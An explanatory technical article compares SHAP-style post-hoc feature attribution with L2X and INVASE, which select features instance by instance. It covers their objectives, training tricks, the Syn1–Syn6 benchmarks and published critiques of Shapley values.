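# Explaining a trained model with SHAP, L2X or INVASE versus training a model that selects its own input features

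## What are the two ways to say which inputs a prediction used?

People who act on a machine-learning model's prediction often want to know which inputs it was based on. A doctor who sees a high risk score for a patient, for example, may want to know whether it came from a blood test or the patient's age. Anyone can see this from the coefficients of a short linear formula, but not from a neural network or a large forest of decision trees, which researchers call black boxes. There are two broad ways to deal with this. A post-hoc method examines the finished model from outside to work out which inputs mattered. With built-in selection, developers instead train a model that must pick a few inputs for each case and predict from those alone.

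Suppose a hospital model estimates the risk of death for people who arrive with chest pain. Each patient is an instance, and the inputs, called features, are age, blood pressure, blood troponin level (a measure of heart injury), a heart scan measurement and a chest X-ray finding. One way to explain a patient's score is to give every feature an attribution score, a number for how much it moved the prediction, such as +0.20 for troponin and −0.01 for blood pressure. Another is feature selection, which gives only a list of the features that mattered. A computer stores this list as a mask, with a 1 for each feature kept and a 0 for each one hidden.

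A selection can be global, the same for all patients, or instance-wise, varying from patient to patient. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, use the chest-pain case to show why the difference matters. If troponin is abnormal, heart imaging is the useful test because it shows how severe the disease is. If troponin is normal, the pain may have nothing to do with the heart, and a chest X-ray may be more informative. A global selection would have to keep both the heart scan and the X-ray for everyone, while an instance-wise selection can drop whichever is irrelevant to a given patient. Troponin is relevant for every patient because it is a switch feature, one whose value determines which other features matter.

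### Outside the model or inside it

Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, make the same distinction between post-hoc methods and what they call model-based interpretability. A post-hoc method doesn't change the predictions, so it doesn't reduce accuracy, but it may describe the model badly. A model with the restriction built in is easier to describe but may predict less accurately, because the developers have fewer models to choose from.

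Both approaches hide features from a model. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) count 26 explanation methods that simulate removing features and observe the effect, including SHAP, the best-known post-hoc method. The two approaches differ in when they hide features. SHAP does it to test a model that had access to every input when it made the prediction being explained. A model with built-in selection does it at every prediction. One network, the selector, reads the whole input and produces a mask that determines which features to hide, and a second network, the predictor, receives only the masked input. Since most networks expect a fixed number of inputs, each hidden feature needs a fill-in value, such as zero, the mean or a random draw.

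In 1996 Robert Tibshirani published LASSO, which fits a linear model with a penalty on the size of the coefficients. The penalty pushes many coefficients to exactly zero, and the remaining features are a global selection, the same for every input. In 2016 Tao Lei, Regina Barzilay and Tommi Jaakkola selected features separately for each input. Their text classifier had to choose a few words of a document, preferably neighbouring ones, and predict from that "rationale" alone. In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP, which computes attribution scores from Shapley values, a rule in game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced L2X, which trains a selector and a predictor, as Lei's method does, but to explain an existing model. L2X picks the same number of features for every input. *INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and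 Schaar, 2019) lets that number vary, so one patient's explanation may list two features and another's six.

Researchers disagree about how to classify L2X and INVASE. Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues (2022) treat both as post-hoc explanation methods in *Explainability as statistical inference*. Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024) list both among models that are explainable by construction in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*. Both classifications are defensible because the same pair of networks can learn from either the true labels in a data set or the outputs of a model that has already been trained.

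### Accuracy, sparsity and fidelity

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are right, but the two approaches measure it on different models. For a post-hoc method, it is the accuracy of the original model, which the explanation doesn't change. For built-in selection, it is the accuracy of the predictor on masked inputs. Chen and colleagues also introduced post-hoc accuracy, which is how often the original model gives the same answer when everything except the selected features is hidden as it gives on the full input. They tested this on a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The network classified about 90% of test reviews correctly. Given only the ten words that L2X had selected from each review, it gave the same answer as before on over 90% of reviews. This second figure measures agreement with the network's earlier answers, so a review that the network misclassifies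 both in full and from ten words still counts as a success.

Sparsity is how few features an explanation or a prediction uses. L2X and INVASE select features directly. SHAP gives each feature a score, so somebody has to choose a cut-off, usually by keeping the k highest scores. Using fewer features generally lowers accuracy, so somebody also has to choose how much accuracy to give up. In their experiments on images, Jethani and colleagues used the sparsest setting that kept accuracy within 5% of a model with access to every feature.

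Fidelity, also called faithfulness, is how well an explanation matches what the prediction depended on. This can mean matching the model's own computation, which Murdoch and colleagues call "descriptive accuracy", or matching the relation between inputs and labels in the data. For example, two blood markers might rise and fall together and both be associated with a higher risk of death, while a model uses only marker A. An explanation faithful to the model gives marker B no credit, but one faithful to the data may well give it some, because B also carries information about who dies. Someone auditing the hospital's software needs the first kind of explanation, while a medical researcher looking for signs of disease is probably better off with the second. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) makes this argument for SHAP, partly with health-survey data on mortality, and concludes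 that neither choice is right in general. Much of the confusion about explanation methods seems to come from not saying which kind is meant. Fidelity is also hard to test, because some of the usual tests can give misleading results.

### The smallest sufficient set

Instance-wise selection has an exact goal. Write x for all the feature values of one instance, y for its label, S for a subset of the features and x_S for the values of the features in S. The goal, as Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, state it, is to find the smallest S for which

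p(y | x_S) = p(y | x).

The expression p(y | x) means the probability of the label y given that the features have the values x. The equation holds when knowing only the selected values gives every label the same probability as knowing all the values. Jethani and colleagues point out that the distribution on both sides can be that of the data or that of a trained model, so the definition can describe fidelity to either one.

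With real data a small S rarely gives exact equality, and the methods settle for coming close. INVASE measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far a distribution q lies from a distribution p:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)], summed over the possible labels y.

The divergence between two distributions p and q is zero if they agree and positive if they do not. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and is zero when the variables are independent. INVASE looks for selected features that make the divergence between p(y | x) and p(y | x_S) small, while L2X looks for features whose mutual information with the label is large. These goals are nearly equivalent, since both lead to training the selector to minimize the average of −log p(y | x_S). L2X does this for a fixed number of features. INVASE instead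 adds a penalty for each feature it selects, with a weight λ that sets how much accuracy to give up for a shorter list.

The distribution p(y | x_S) conditions only on the values of the selected features, so it excludes the fact that a selector used the whole input to choose S over other subsets. Leakage occurs when a predictor learns to use this choice as a second source of information.

### Six data sets with a known answer

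For real patients, nobody knows the correct S, so researchers test the methods on artificial data whose labels come from a rule they wrote themselves. Many papers use the same six data sets, Syn1 to Syn6. Each instance has eleven features, X1 to X11, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A formula computes a score U from some of these features, and the label is 1 with probability 1 / (1 + e^U) and 0 otherwise. Experiments usually use 10,000 instances for training and another 10,000 for testing.

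| Data set | Score U | Relevant features |
|---|---|---|
| Syn1 | X1·X2 | X1, X2 |
| Syn2 | X3² + X4² + X5² + X6² − 4 | X3 to X6 |
| Syn3 | −10 sin(0.2·X7) + abs(X8) + X9 + exp(−X10) − 2.4 | X7 to X10 |
| Syn4 | Syn1 if X11 < 0, otherwise Syn2 | three or five, including X11 |
| Syn5 | Syn1 if X11 < 0, otherwise Syn3 | three or five, including X11 |
| Syn6 | Syn2 if X11 < 0, otherwise Syn3 | five, including X11 |

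In Syn1 to Syn3 a global selection is enough. In Syn4 to Syn6 the feature X11 plays the part that troponin plays for the chest-pain patients. Written out, Syn4 is:

- If X11 < 0, then U = X1·X2, and the relevant features are X1, X2 and X11.
- If X11 ≥ 0, then U = X3² + X4² + X5² + X6² − 4, and the relevant features are X3, X4, X5, X6 and X11.

X11 belongs on both lists even though it appears in neither formula for U. For an instance with X1 = 1, X2 = 2 and X11 = −0.5, U = 2 and the label is 1 with probability 0.12. If X11 is hidden, there is an even chance that the other formula applies, under which the label is 1 about 56% of the time on average. The probability then becomes about 0.34, a KL divergence of 0.13 (in natural logarithms) from the correct answer, so X1 and X2 without the switch fail the definition. X1 without X2 fails by a wider margin because, as Chen and colleagues note of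 an earlier version of Syn1, each of the two features is independent of the label and only the pair has an effect.

Papers print different formulas for Syn3. Jethani and colleagues use the version in the table, as do Ellinson and colleagues. Oosterhuis and colleagues use sin(2·X7) and 2·|X8| and leave out the 2.4, as does *Copula for Instance-wise Feature Selection and Ranking* (2023). The relevant features are the same in both versions, but the difficulty may differ. For most values of X7, sin(0.2·X7) is nearly a straight line, whereas sin(2·X7) rises and falls. Results on Syn3, Syn5 and Syn6 from different papers are therefore not strictly comparable.

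The correct answer on these data sets is the rule behind the data, but a post-hoc method describes a model, which may not have learned that rule. Chen and colleagues, who built the forerunners of the Syn sets, considered it safe to assume from the error rate that their network had learned the important features. That assumption can fail. Oosterhuis and colleagues trained a predictor on all eleven features of Syn4, and it ranked a random instance with label 1 above a random instance with label 0 only 56% of the time. Guessing gives 50%, and a predictor with only the relevant features reached 82%. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of the first predictor could easily name the wrong features and score poorly.

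The scoring uses two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of the relevant features that a method selects. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the share of the selected features that are irrelevant. For example, a Syn4 instance with X11 = 0.8 has five relevant features. If a method selects X1, X3, X4 and X5, it has found three of the five, so its TPR is 60%, and one of its four selections is irrelevant, so its FDR is 25%. Selecting all eleven features would raise the TPR to 100% but also raise the FDR to 55%, so neither rate means much without the other.

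Both rates can mislead on the data sets with a switch. When X11 is negative in Syn4, a method that must always pick five features has to include at least two irrelevant ones, so its FDR on those instances is at least 40% however well it ranks the features. Ellinson and colleagues therefore also give results for SHAP, LIME (another post-hoc method) and L2X with three and four features. The TPR can also make a method look better than it is. A method that returns X3 to X6 for the instance above but omits the switch has a TPR of 80% and an FDR of zero, even if it omits the switch on every such instance. Jethani and colleagues therefore report separately how often each method selects X11.

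## How does SHAP divide credit for a prediction, and what does its answer mean?

SHAP takes the difference between a model's prediction for one instance and its average prediction, and divides it among the features. If a hospital model predicts a 10% risk of death on average and 34% for one patient, that patient's attribution scores add up to 24 percentage points. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed the rule behind these scores in 1953.

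Suppose the members of a team join one at a time, in random order. Each new member changes what the team can earn, by an amount that may depend on who is already there. A member's Shapley value is the average of these changes over all possible orders. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treated the features as the members and the prediction as the earnings. Write d for the number of features, and v(S) for the model's expected output given only the features in a subset S. The score of feature i is then

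φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over all subsets S that leave out i.

The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second is what feature i adds to S.

For example, suppose a model outputs 1 if two features, x1 and x2, are both 1, and outputs 0 otherwise. Each feature is an independent fair coin flip, and we want to explain the output for x1 = 1, x2 = 1. If we know neither feature, the expected output is 0.25. If we know that one of them is 1, it is 0.5, and if we know that both are, it is 1. So x1 adds 0.25 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, which gives it an average score of 0.375. x2 gets the same score. The two scores add up to 0.75, the difference between the prediction of 1 and the average prediction of 0.25.

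Shapley's rule is the only one that satisfies all of these conditions:

- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to the whole gap.
- **Symmetry:** two features that add the same amount to every subset get the same score.
- **Dummy:** a feature that adds nothing to any subset gets zero.
- **Additivity:** if v is the sum of two other value functions, each feature's score is the sum of its scores under those two.

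Lundberg and Lee derived the same formula from a slightly different list of conditions. One of them, consistency, requires that a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before to every subset of the other features. Methods such as LIME, which also explain a prediction as a sum of scores but use a different formula, can violate consistency or produce scores that don't add up to the prediction.

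All of these conditions concern v. They hold for any choice of v(S), including a poor one.

### Estimating the scores

The number of subsets doubles with each added feature. The eleven features of the Syn data sets have 2,048 subsets, which a computer can go through one by one. An image cut into 196 patches has about 10⁵⁹ subsets, too many to go through.

Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP avoids the full sum by fitting a linear formula, with one coefficient per feature, to the model's outputs on a sample of subsets. Each subset gets the weight

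(d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|) ],

where C(d, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. With these weights and every subset included, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. In the coin-flip example, the best coefficient for each feature on its own would be 0.25, but the two must add up to 0.75, and the compromise with the smallest squared error is 0.375 each. The weights favour subsets that are almost empty or almost full. With eleven features, a subset of one feature counts 126 times as much as a subset of five.

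An exact KernelSHAP calculation for d features takes time proportional to 2ᵈ + d³, so for larger inputs people use a sample of feature subsets. The standard software draws 2,440 subsets by default for 196 features, and it must repeat the calculation for every new instance.

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) presents TreeSHAP, a faster method for forests and boosted trees that works through the branches of each tree instead of sampling subsets. Its running time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth, instead of doubling with each added feature. An earlier tree method by Saabas was also fast but failed the consistency condition, so a feature could lose credit in the explanation even when its influence in the model increased.

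For neural networks the fastest option is an amortised explainer, a network that outputs all the scores for an instance in a single pass. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) trains one without needing known Shapley values, which would take far too much computation to obtain for many instances. Each training step draws a random instance and a random subset S, using KernelSHAP's weights as the probabilities for S. The penalty is the squared difference between v(S) − v(∅), where ∅ is the empty subset, and the sum of the explainer's scores for the features in S. If the scores also have to add up to the full gap, the explainer with the smallest possible average penalty outputs exact Shapley values.

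FastSHAP explained 1,000 images in 0.04 minutes, while KernelSHAP took 454 minutes for images from the CIFAR-10 collection and 1,090 for images from Imagenette. Training FastSHAP took 694 minutes for CIFAR-10 and 146 for Imagenette, so it saves time overall only after roughly 1,500 CIFAR-10 images or 135 Imagenette images. KernelSHAP is probably the better choice for a hospital that wants to explain a few dozen predictions. Users can also reduce KernelSHAP's error by sampling more subsets, whereas waiting longer doesn't change a trained explainer's answer.

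Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024) simplified the training further in *Stochastic Amortization*. They ran KernelSHAP briefly on each training image and trained a network to predict the resulting rough scores. This works because a network trained on squared error learns the average of its targets, so errors that average out to zero only slow the training down. However, the network also learns any systematic errors. When the researchers used an estimator with a known bias, the results were poor, as their theory predicted.

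When trained on unbiased estimates, the network produced more accurate scores than those it had learned from. Its error was similar to that of KernelSHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 samples per image, although its training scores used about a tenth as many samples. With the same amount of computation, it was more accurate than running KernelSHAP separately on each image for collections of 250 to 10,000 images. It was about as accurate as FastSHAP.

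Several newer papers adapt amortisation to other kinds of model. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains on estimates that each come from a single sample. For text classifiers, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) instead computes reliable scores first and then trains a language model to reproduce them. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) handles neural operators, networks that take a whole function as input, such as the starting state of a physical system. *ShapleyOG* (2026) still works on one instance at a time, estimating Shapley values with Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting an unknown function from a limited number of measurements.

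*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) uses amortisation for a different purpose, to compare several definitions of v(S). Each definition has its own software and sampling error, so it is hard to tell whether two sets of scores differ because of the definition or the algorithm. Estimating all the definitions' scores in the same way rules out the algorithm as the cause.

### What replaces a hidden feature

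The two main definitions of v(S) differ in how they fill in the features outside S. Marginal fill-in takes their values from randomly chosen instances, while conditional fill-in takes them only from instances that match the known features. Many papers call the first interventional or off-manifold and the second observational or on-manifold.

The two agree in the coin-flip example because the features are independent. We now add a third feature, x3, that always equals x1 and that the model ignores. The instance is x1 = x2 = x3 = 1.

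| Known features | v(S), marginal | v(S), conditional |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| x1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x3 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| x1, x2 | 1 | 1 |
| x1, x3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x2, x3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| all three | 1 | 1 |

Under marginal fill-in, x3 never adds anything and gets 0, while x1 and x2 each keep 0.375. Under conditional fill-in, x3 gives the same information as x1. It adds 0.25 in the two of six orders where it comes first, and 0.5 in the one order where it comes after x2 but before x1, so its score is 1/6. By symmetry x1 also gets 1/6, and x2 gets 5/12.

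So x1 has lost more than half of its credit to a feature that the model doesn't use. The score of x2 has also risen, from 0.375 to about 0.417, although nothing about x2 has changed. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) derives this effect in general form and explains how it matters for audits. If one of two matching features is a sensitive attribute such as ethnicity, two auditors can get different scores for the same model just because only one of them included the other feature in the analysis.

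Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional fill-in. Because this is hard to compute, they approximated it by assuming that features are independent, which gives marginal fill-in. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the definition is wrong and that SHAP should use marginal fill-in. They treat the model's inputs as causes of its output, so they find the effect of one input by setting its value and letting the others vary as usual. Setting x1 this way does not change x3, even if the two always match in real patients. Marginal fill-in calculates the effect of this intervention, and it always gives zero credit to a feature that the model ignores.

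The main objection to marginal fill-in is that it creates inputs that could never occur. In the example, it pairs x1 = 1 with x3 = 0. In hospital data, it might combine one patient's pregnancy with another patient's age of 80. Nobody trained or tested the model on such inputs, so the outputs that go into the scores may be arbitrary, and two models that agree on every real instance can get different explanations. People can also build models that look harmless under SHAP but behave differently in use.

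In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) measured how much harm this can do. They made artificial data with 20 features that normally all sit near 0 or all near 1. In the outliers, the first five features sit near the opposite value from the rest. A model detected every outlier, so a correct explanation should give those five features the highest scores. With marginal fill-in, about a quarter of the explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. Conditional fill-in produced far fewer wrong explanations. But an outlier detector is an especially hard case for the marginal method, because splicing two normal instances together often produces an outlier.

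Frye and colleagues also show that as a model's output approaches the true probability p(y | x), v(S) approaches p(y | x_S), which also appears in the definition of the smallest sufficient set. The conditional scores then divide up the information in the data about the label. To check this, they predicted LSD use from ten other yes-or-no answers in a drug survey, training a separate forest for each of the 1,024 subsets of answers. The conditional scores of a single forest matched the average gains in accuracy from adding each answer.

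*True to the Model or True to the Data?* tries to settle the dispute by recommending each method for a different purpose. It recommends marginal fill-in for a bank's customers, who want to know what to change to get a loan from this particular model. In a test on real loan data, simulated applicants reset their features to the average one at a time, in order of score. Their predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. That result was nearly guaranteed because the model was a logistic regression. In a linear formula, a feature's marginal score is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly what resetting the feature removes.

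In the second test, which was about discovery, the researchers took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, chose 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response that depended only on those 40. They then ranked the genes by their scores in a LASSO model. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40. LASSO tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others, and conditional fill-in gives the dropped genes some credit. However, marginal scores spread credit similarly when the researchers switched to a model that shares weight among correlated genes. Someone who wants to learn about the data can therefore change either the explanation or the model.

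The disagreement continues. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the value function "often the most consequential modelling choice" and, like the 2020 paper, says marginal scores are for debugging and conditional scores are for measuring what is predictive in the data. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) tries to combine the two by splitting the scores into a part from the model and a part from the links between features. Conditional fill-in also requires an estimate of how the features depend on one another, and errors in that estimate pass into the scores. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) examines this practical drawback.

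Anyone reading a SHAP chart needs to find out which kind of score it shows, because the software's name doesn't always make this clear. KernelSHAP normally produces marginal scores. FastSHAP by default trains an extra network to imitate the model on masked inputs, which amounts to conditional fill-in. The original TreeSHAP estimated conditional averages from the share of training instances in each branch, but Frye and colleagues found that its scores in the drug survey were closer to the marginal ones. Janzing and colleagues note that TreeSHAP's developers later switched to marginal averages.

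### From scores to a short list

SHAP usually gives a nonzero score to every feature that has any influence. LIME's regression can include a penalty that favours explanations with few features, but Lundberg and Lee show that the regression returns Shapley values only if this penalty is zero. A short list of features therefore depends on a cut-off chosen by the user. For a classifier, the user also chooses which class to explain, and the resulting list can reveal that class.

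The k features with the highest SHAP scores are not always the best k to know for predicting the model's output. Take a model that outputs 3A + B, where A and B are independent fair coin flips (0 or 1), and add a feature A′ that is a copy of A. When all three are 1, the output is 4, compared with an average output of 2. Conditional SHAP divides the difference into 0.75 for A, 0.75 for A′ and 0.5 for B. Knowing the top two, A and A′, narrows the output only to 3 or 4, while knowing A and B determines it. Marginal SHAP ranks A and B highest here because the model ignores A′, but for a model that outputs 1.5A + 1.5A′ + B, it also ranks A and A′ above B.

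Sometimes no short list of features can explain a prediction. Kumar and colleagues consider a model that multiplies its features together, where the features are independent and average zero. If even one feature is unknown, the expected output is zero, so v(S) is zero for every subset except the full set. SHAP therefore gives each of the d features the same score, f(x)/d. With inputs of 10, 1 and 1, each gets 3.33. Equal scores are reasonable when every feature is indispensable, but a list of the top two would suggest that those two account for most of the prediction, when the expected output is still zero if the third is unknown.

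These failures occur because a SHAP score is an average over all subsets of features, while sufficiency is a property of a single subset. Methods that search directly for a sufficient set can avoid choosing both A and its copy, because the second adds nothing once the first is included.

### Can exact scores mislead?

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva argue that Shapley values are the wrong measure even when calculated exactly. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that irrelevant features can get nonzero scores, relevant features can get zero, and an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one.

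A small example shows how an irrelevant feature can get a nonzero score. Let a model output 1 if x1 = 1 or x2 = 0, with both features fair coin flips, and explain its output of 1 for x1 = 1, x2 = 1. The value of x1 guarantees this output, so x2 is irrelevant. But the average output is 0.75, and learning only that x2 = 1 lowers the expected output to 0.5. SHAP gives x1 a score of 0.375 and x2 a score of −0.125. A relevant feature can similarly score zero if it raises the expected output when added to some subsets of the other features, lowers it when added to others, and the effects cancel.

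The score of −0.125 is correct as a summary of the model, in which x2 = 1 usually counts against an output of 1. It is misleading for someone who wants to know what this particular output needed, since the output would have been the same whatever the value of x2. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) warns that such scores will "inevitably" lead people in high-risk fields to trust unimportant features and overlook important ones, but the evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. The original experiments enumerated all functions of a few features, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) acknowledges that this approach doesn't scale to more. The experiments show that misleading scores exist, but not how common they are in a hospital model with 50 inputs. *Explainability is NOT a Game* also reports little or no correlation between exact Shapley values and the output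 of the SHAP software, which is a separate problem of estimation.

The same group has since looked for scores without these faults, in papers including *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (2024) and one by Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva on correcting SHAP scores. One possible correction keeps Shapley's formula but sets v(S) to 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the example above, x1 then gets 1 and x2 gets 0. Checking a guarantee can take a lot of computation, because it means confirming that no combination of values for the remaining features changes the prediction. This is feasible for a decision tree but much harder for a large neural network.

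SHAP scores can also mislead people who use them to decide what to change. Suppose x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and a person has x = 1. One model outputs 2x. Another, from Kumar and colleagues, outputs 2 − (x − 1)². Both models output 2 for this person and have an average output of 0, so x gets a SHAP score of 2 in both. But raising x increases the output of the first model and lowers the output of the second, so the score doesn't show which way the output would move.

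Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) generalized this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their result covers methods that meet two conditions. The scores must add up to the gap between the prediction and the average prediction, and when the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's score must depend only on its own function. For any instance, any feature and any two ways the output might respond to small changes in that feature, such as rising and falling, a rich enough class of models contains two that respond in those ways but give the feature the same score. A class is rich enough if it includes simple piecewise-linear functions. No test based on the score can then be guaranteed to tell the two models apart better than random guessing. The result applies to neural networks but not to linear models.

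The proof concerns the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on five tabular and three image data sets. They used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that examine the model only near the instance, such as LIME and gradients, did much better on some of the tabular data. On the image data, every method was close to guessing.

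This is strong evidence against using SHAP to advise a loan applicant or to test whether a model reacts to a watermark on an X-ray. The scores may still be correct as shares of the gap between the prediction and the average prediction, which is all that Shapley's conditions promise. The theorem doesn't cover conditional SHAP when features are correlated, because conditional SHAP can then give credit to a feature whose own function is zero. That exception doesn't help the loan applicant, who could spend months improving something the model ignores.

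For questions of this kind, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend repeatedly changing the feature and rerunning the model. They calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect with over 90% reliability whether a reasonably smooth model is sensitive to small changes in ten features. Their own SHAP calculations on tabular data used 500 subsets with 100 fill-ins each, or about 50,000 runs per instance, so the direct test need not take more runs than SHAP. The number of runs rises steeply, however, when features have to change together.

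Correlated features also make the order of the scores unstable. If two blood markers carry nearly the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies on marker A and the next an equally accurate model that relies on marker B. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful to each model, stay the same across such models and order every pair of features. A faithful ranking must put A first for one model and B first for the other, so it can't stay the same. Averaging the scores over many trained models makes the ranking more stable, but the result no longer describes the one model the hospital uses.

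## How do L2X and INVASE learn to pick features?

L2X and INVASE each train a selector to find a small set of features that is enough to predict a label or another model's output. The selector produces a mask, with a 1 for each feature it keeps and a 0 for each one it drops. Training uses a gradient, which measures how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. A slight change in the selector's weights usually leaves the mask and the error unchanged, so the gradient is zero and can't be used to improve the selector. L2X solves this by allowing mask entries between 0 and 1. INVASE keeps every entry at 0 or 1 and trains the selector by trial and error.

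### What L2X maximizes

Chen and colleagues start from a trained model that gives each label y a probability p(y | x). The user chooses a number k, and the aim is to select the k features with the highest mutual information with the model's output. They prove that the best selector picks, for each instance, the subset S that minimizes

Σ p(y | x) × [−log p(y | x_S)], summed over the possible labels y.

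The term −log p(y | x_S) measures how surprising the model's output y would be to someone who knew only the selected features. The best k features are the ones that minimize this surprise on average.

p(y | x_S) is unknown, and calculating it would mean averaging the model's output over the possible values of the hidden features, separately for every subset. A 400-word review has about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ subsets of ten words. L2X instead trains a second network, the predictor, to output an estimate q(y | x_S), called a variational approximation. For any q, the average of log q(y | x_S) can't exceed the average of log p(y | x_S), and the two are equal only when q is correct. A poor predictor can therefore make a set of features look less informative than it is, but not more. This guarantee holds only if the predictor uses nothing but the values of the selected features, so it fails when there is leakage.

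The selector and predictor train together to maximize the average of Σ p(y | x) log q(y | x_S). Training requires only inputs and the original model's outputs, not true labels. L2X multiplies the input by the mask, which sets each hidden feature to zero. This keeps the number of inputs the same, so a single predictor can handle every subset, but it can't distinguish a hidden feature from one whose value really is zero.

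### How L2X draws k features

The selector gives every feature a score, and the scores determine probabilities p₁ to p_d that add up to 1. One way to draw a feature with these probabilities is to add a random number Gᵢ to each log pᵢ and take the feature with the largest total. Each Gᵢ comes from the Gumbel distribution, which means it equals −log(−log u) for a random u between 0 and 1. Taking the largest total is still a jump, so L2X replaces it with a smooth formula:

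Cᵢ = exp[(log pᵢ + Gᵢ) / τ] / Σⱼ exp[(log pⱼ + Gⱼ) / τ].

The number τ, called the temperature, controls how close the result is to selecting a single feature. If the totals for three features are −0.5, −0.8 and −2.0, a temperature of 1 gives 0.51, 0.38 and 0.11. A temperature of 0.1, which Chen and colleagues used, gives 0.95, 0.05 and 0.00. This is almost a mask that selects the first feature, but it changes smoothly with the selector's scores, so the gradient is no longer zero. This method is called the Gumbel-softmax trick, and the values Cᵢ follow a Concrete distribution.

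To select k features, L2X makes k independent random draws, each of which assigns a value to every feature, and keeps the largest of each feature's k values. More than one draw can pick the same feature, so during training the predictor often receives fewer than k features. If k is 4 and the selector divides its probability equally among four features, the predictor receives about 2.7 of them on average. After training, L2X stops drawing at random and returns the k features with the highest scores.

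L2X selects the same number of features, k, for every instance because k is the number of draws. The user has to set k in advance because L2X's objective doesn't penalize extra features. Adding a feature never reduces the information about the output, so a selector that could choose its own k could include every feature without doing worse on the objective. A large k also takes a lot of memory because the selector's output grows with k, according to *Unsupervised Dynamic Feature Selection for Robust Latent Spaces in Vision Tasks* (2025).

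L2X selects a fixed number of features, k, because it makes k draws and has no penalty on the number selected. Ellinson and colleagues attribute the fixed k to the Gumbel-softmax trick, but the trick doesn't require it. *Copula for Instance-wise Feature Selection and Ranking* uses the trick to make a smooth yes-or-no draw for each feature and penalizes the number selected, so that number varies by instance.

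### How INVASE learns without a smooth mask

INVASE charges a price for each feature instead of fixing the number. Yoon (2020), in *End-to-End Machine Learning Frameworks for Medicine*, a doctoral dissertation by the method's lead developer, gives the goal as minimizing the average of

KL( p(y | x) ‖ p(y | x_S) ) + λ |S|,

where |S| is the number of selected features and λ is the price of each.

INVASE trains three networks. The selector outputs a probability for each feature, and an independent random draw with that probability (a Bernoulli draw) decides whether the feature is selected. The predictor receives the selected values, with zeros for the rest. It also receives the selection mask, so it can distinguish a hidden feature from a true zero. The baseline network receives every feature and predicts the same label.

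The selector's probabilities don't have to add up to 1, so the number of selected features can vary. Suppose the selector outputs 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 for three of a patient's eleven features and 0.05 for each of the others. The mask then has three features on average, because the eleven probabilities add up to 3. For another patient the sum might be five. According to *Bayesian Importance of Features (BIF)* (Adamczewski, Harder and Park, 2020), a threshold on the probabilities determines how many features the final explanation lists.

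Write π(S) for the probability that the selector's draws produce the mask S. This is the product of pᵢ for every selected feature and 1 − pᵢ for every other one. INVASE draws a mask, measures how well the predictor does with it, and moves the selector's weights against

[ predictor's loss − baseline's loss + λ |S| ] × ∇ log π(S).

Each loss is −log of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. The last factor, ∇ log π(S), is the direction of change in the selector's weights that makes the mask S more likely. When the number in brackets is large, the step makes that mask less likely. Because ∇π(S) = π(S) ∇ log π(S), the gradient of an average over all masks is itself an average that INVASE can estimate by drawing a few masks. INVASE doesn't have to differentiate the number in brackets with respect to the mask, so |S| can change in jumps.

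This technique comes from reinforcement learning and is called an actor-critic method. An actor tries out choices, and a critic scores the results. In INVASE, the selector is the actor, and the predictor's loss provides the score.

Subtracting the baseline reduces the variance of the gradient, the amount by which it changes from one random draw to the next, without changing its average. The probabilities of all masks add up to 1, so making some masks more likely makes others less likely, and the average of ∇ log π(S) over the selector's own draws is zero. The baseline's loss is the same whichever mask INVASE draws, so subtracting it adds zero to the average gradient and, as Jethani and colleagues also point out, leaves the goal the same. Learning from random trials still takes time, which Ellinson and colleagues give as the reason that INVASE trains slowly.

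### One instance through both methods

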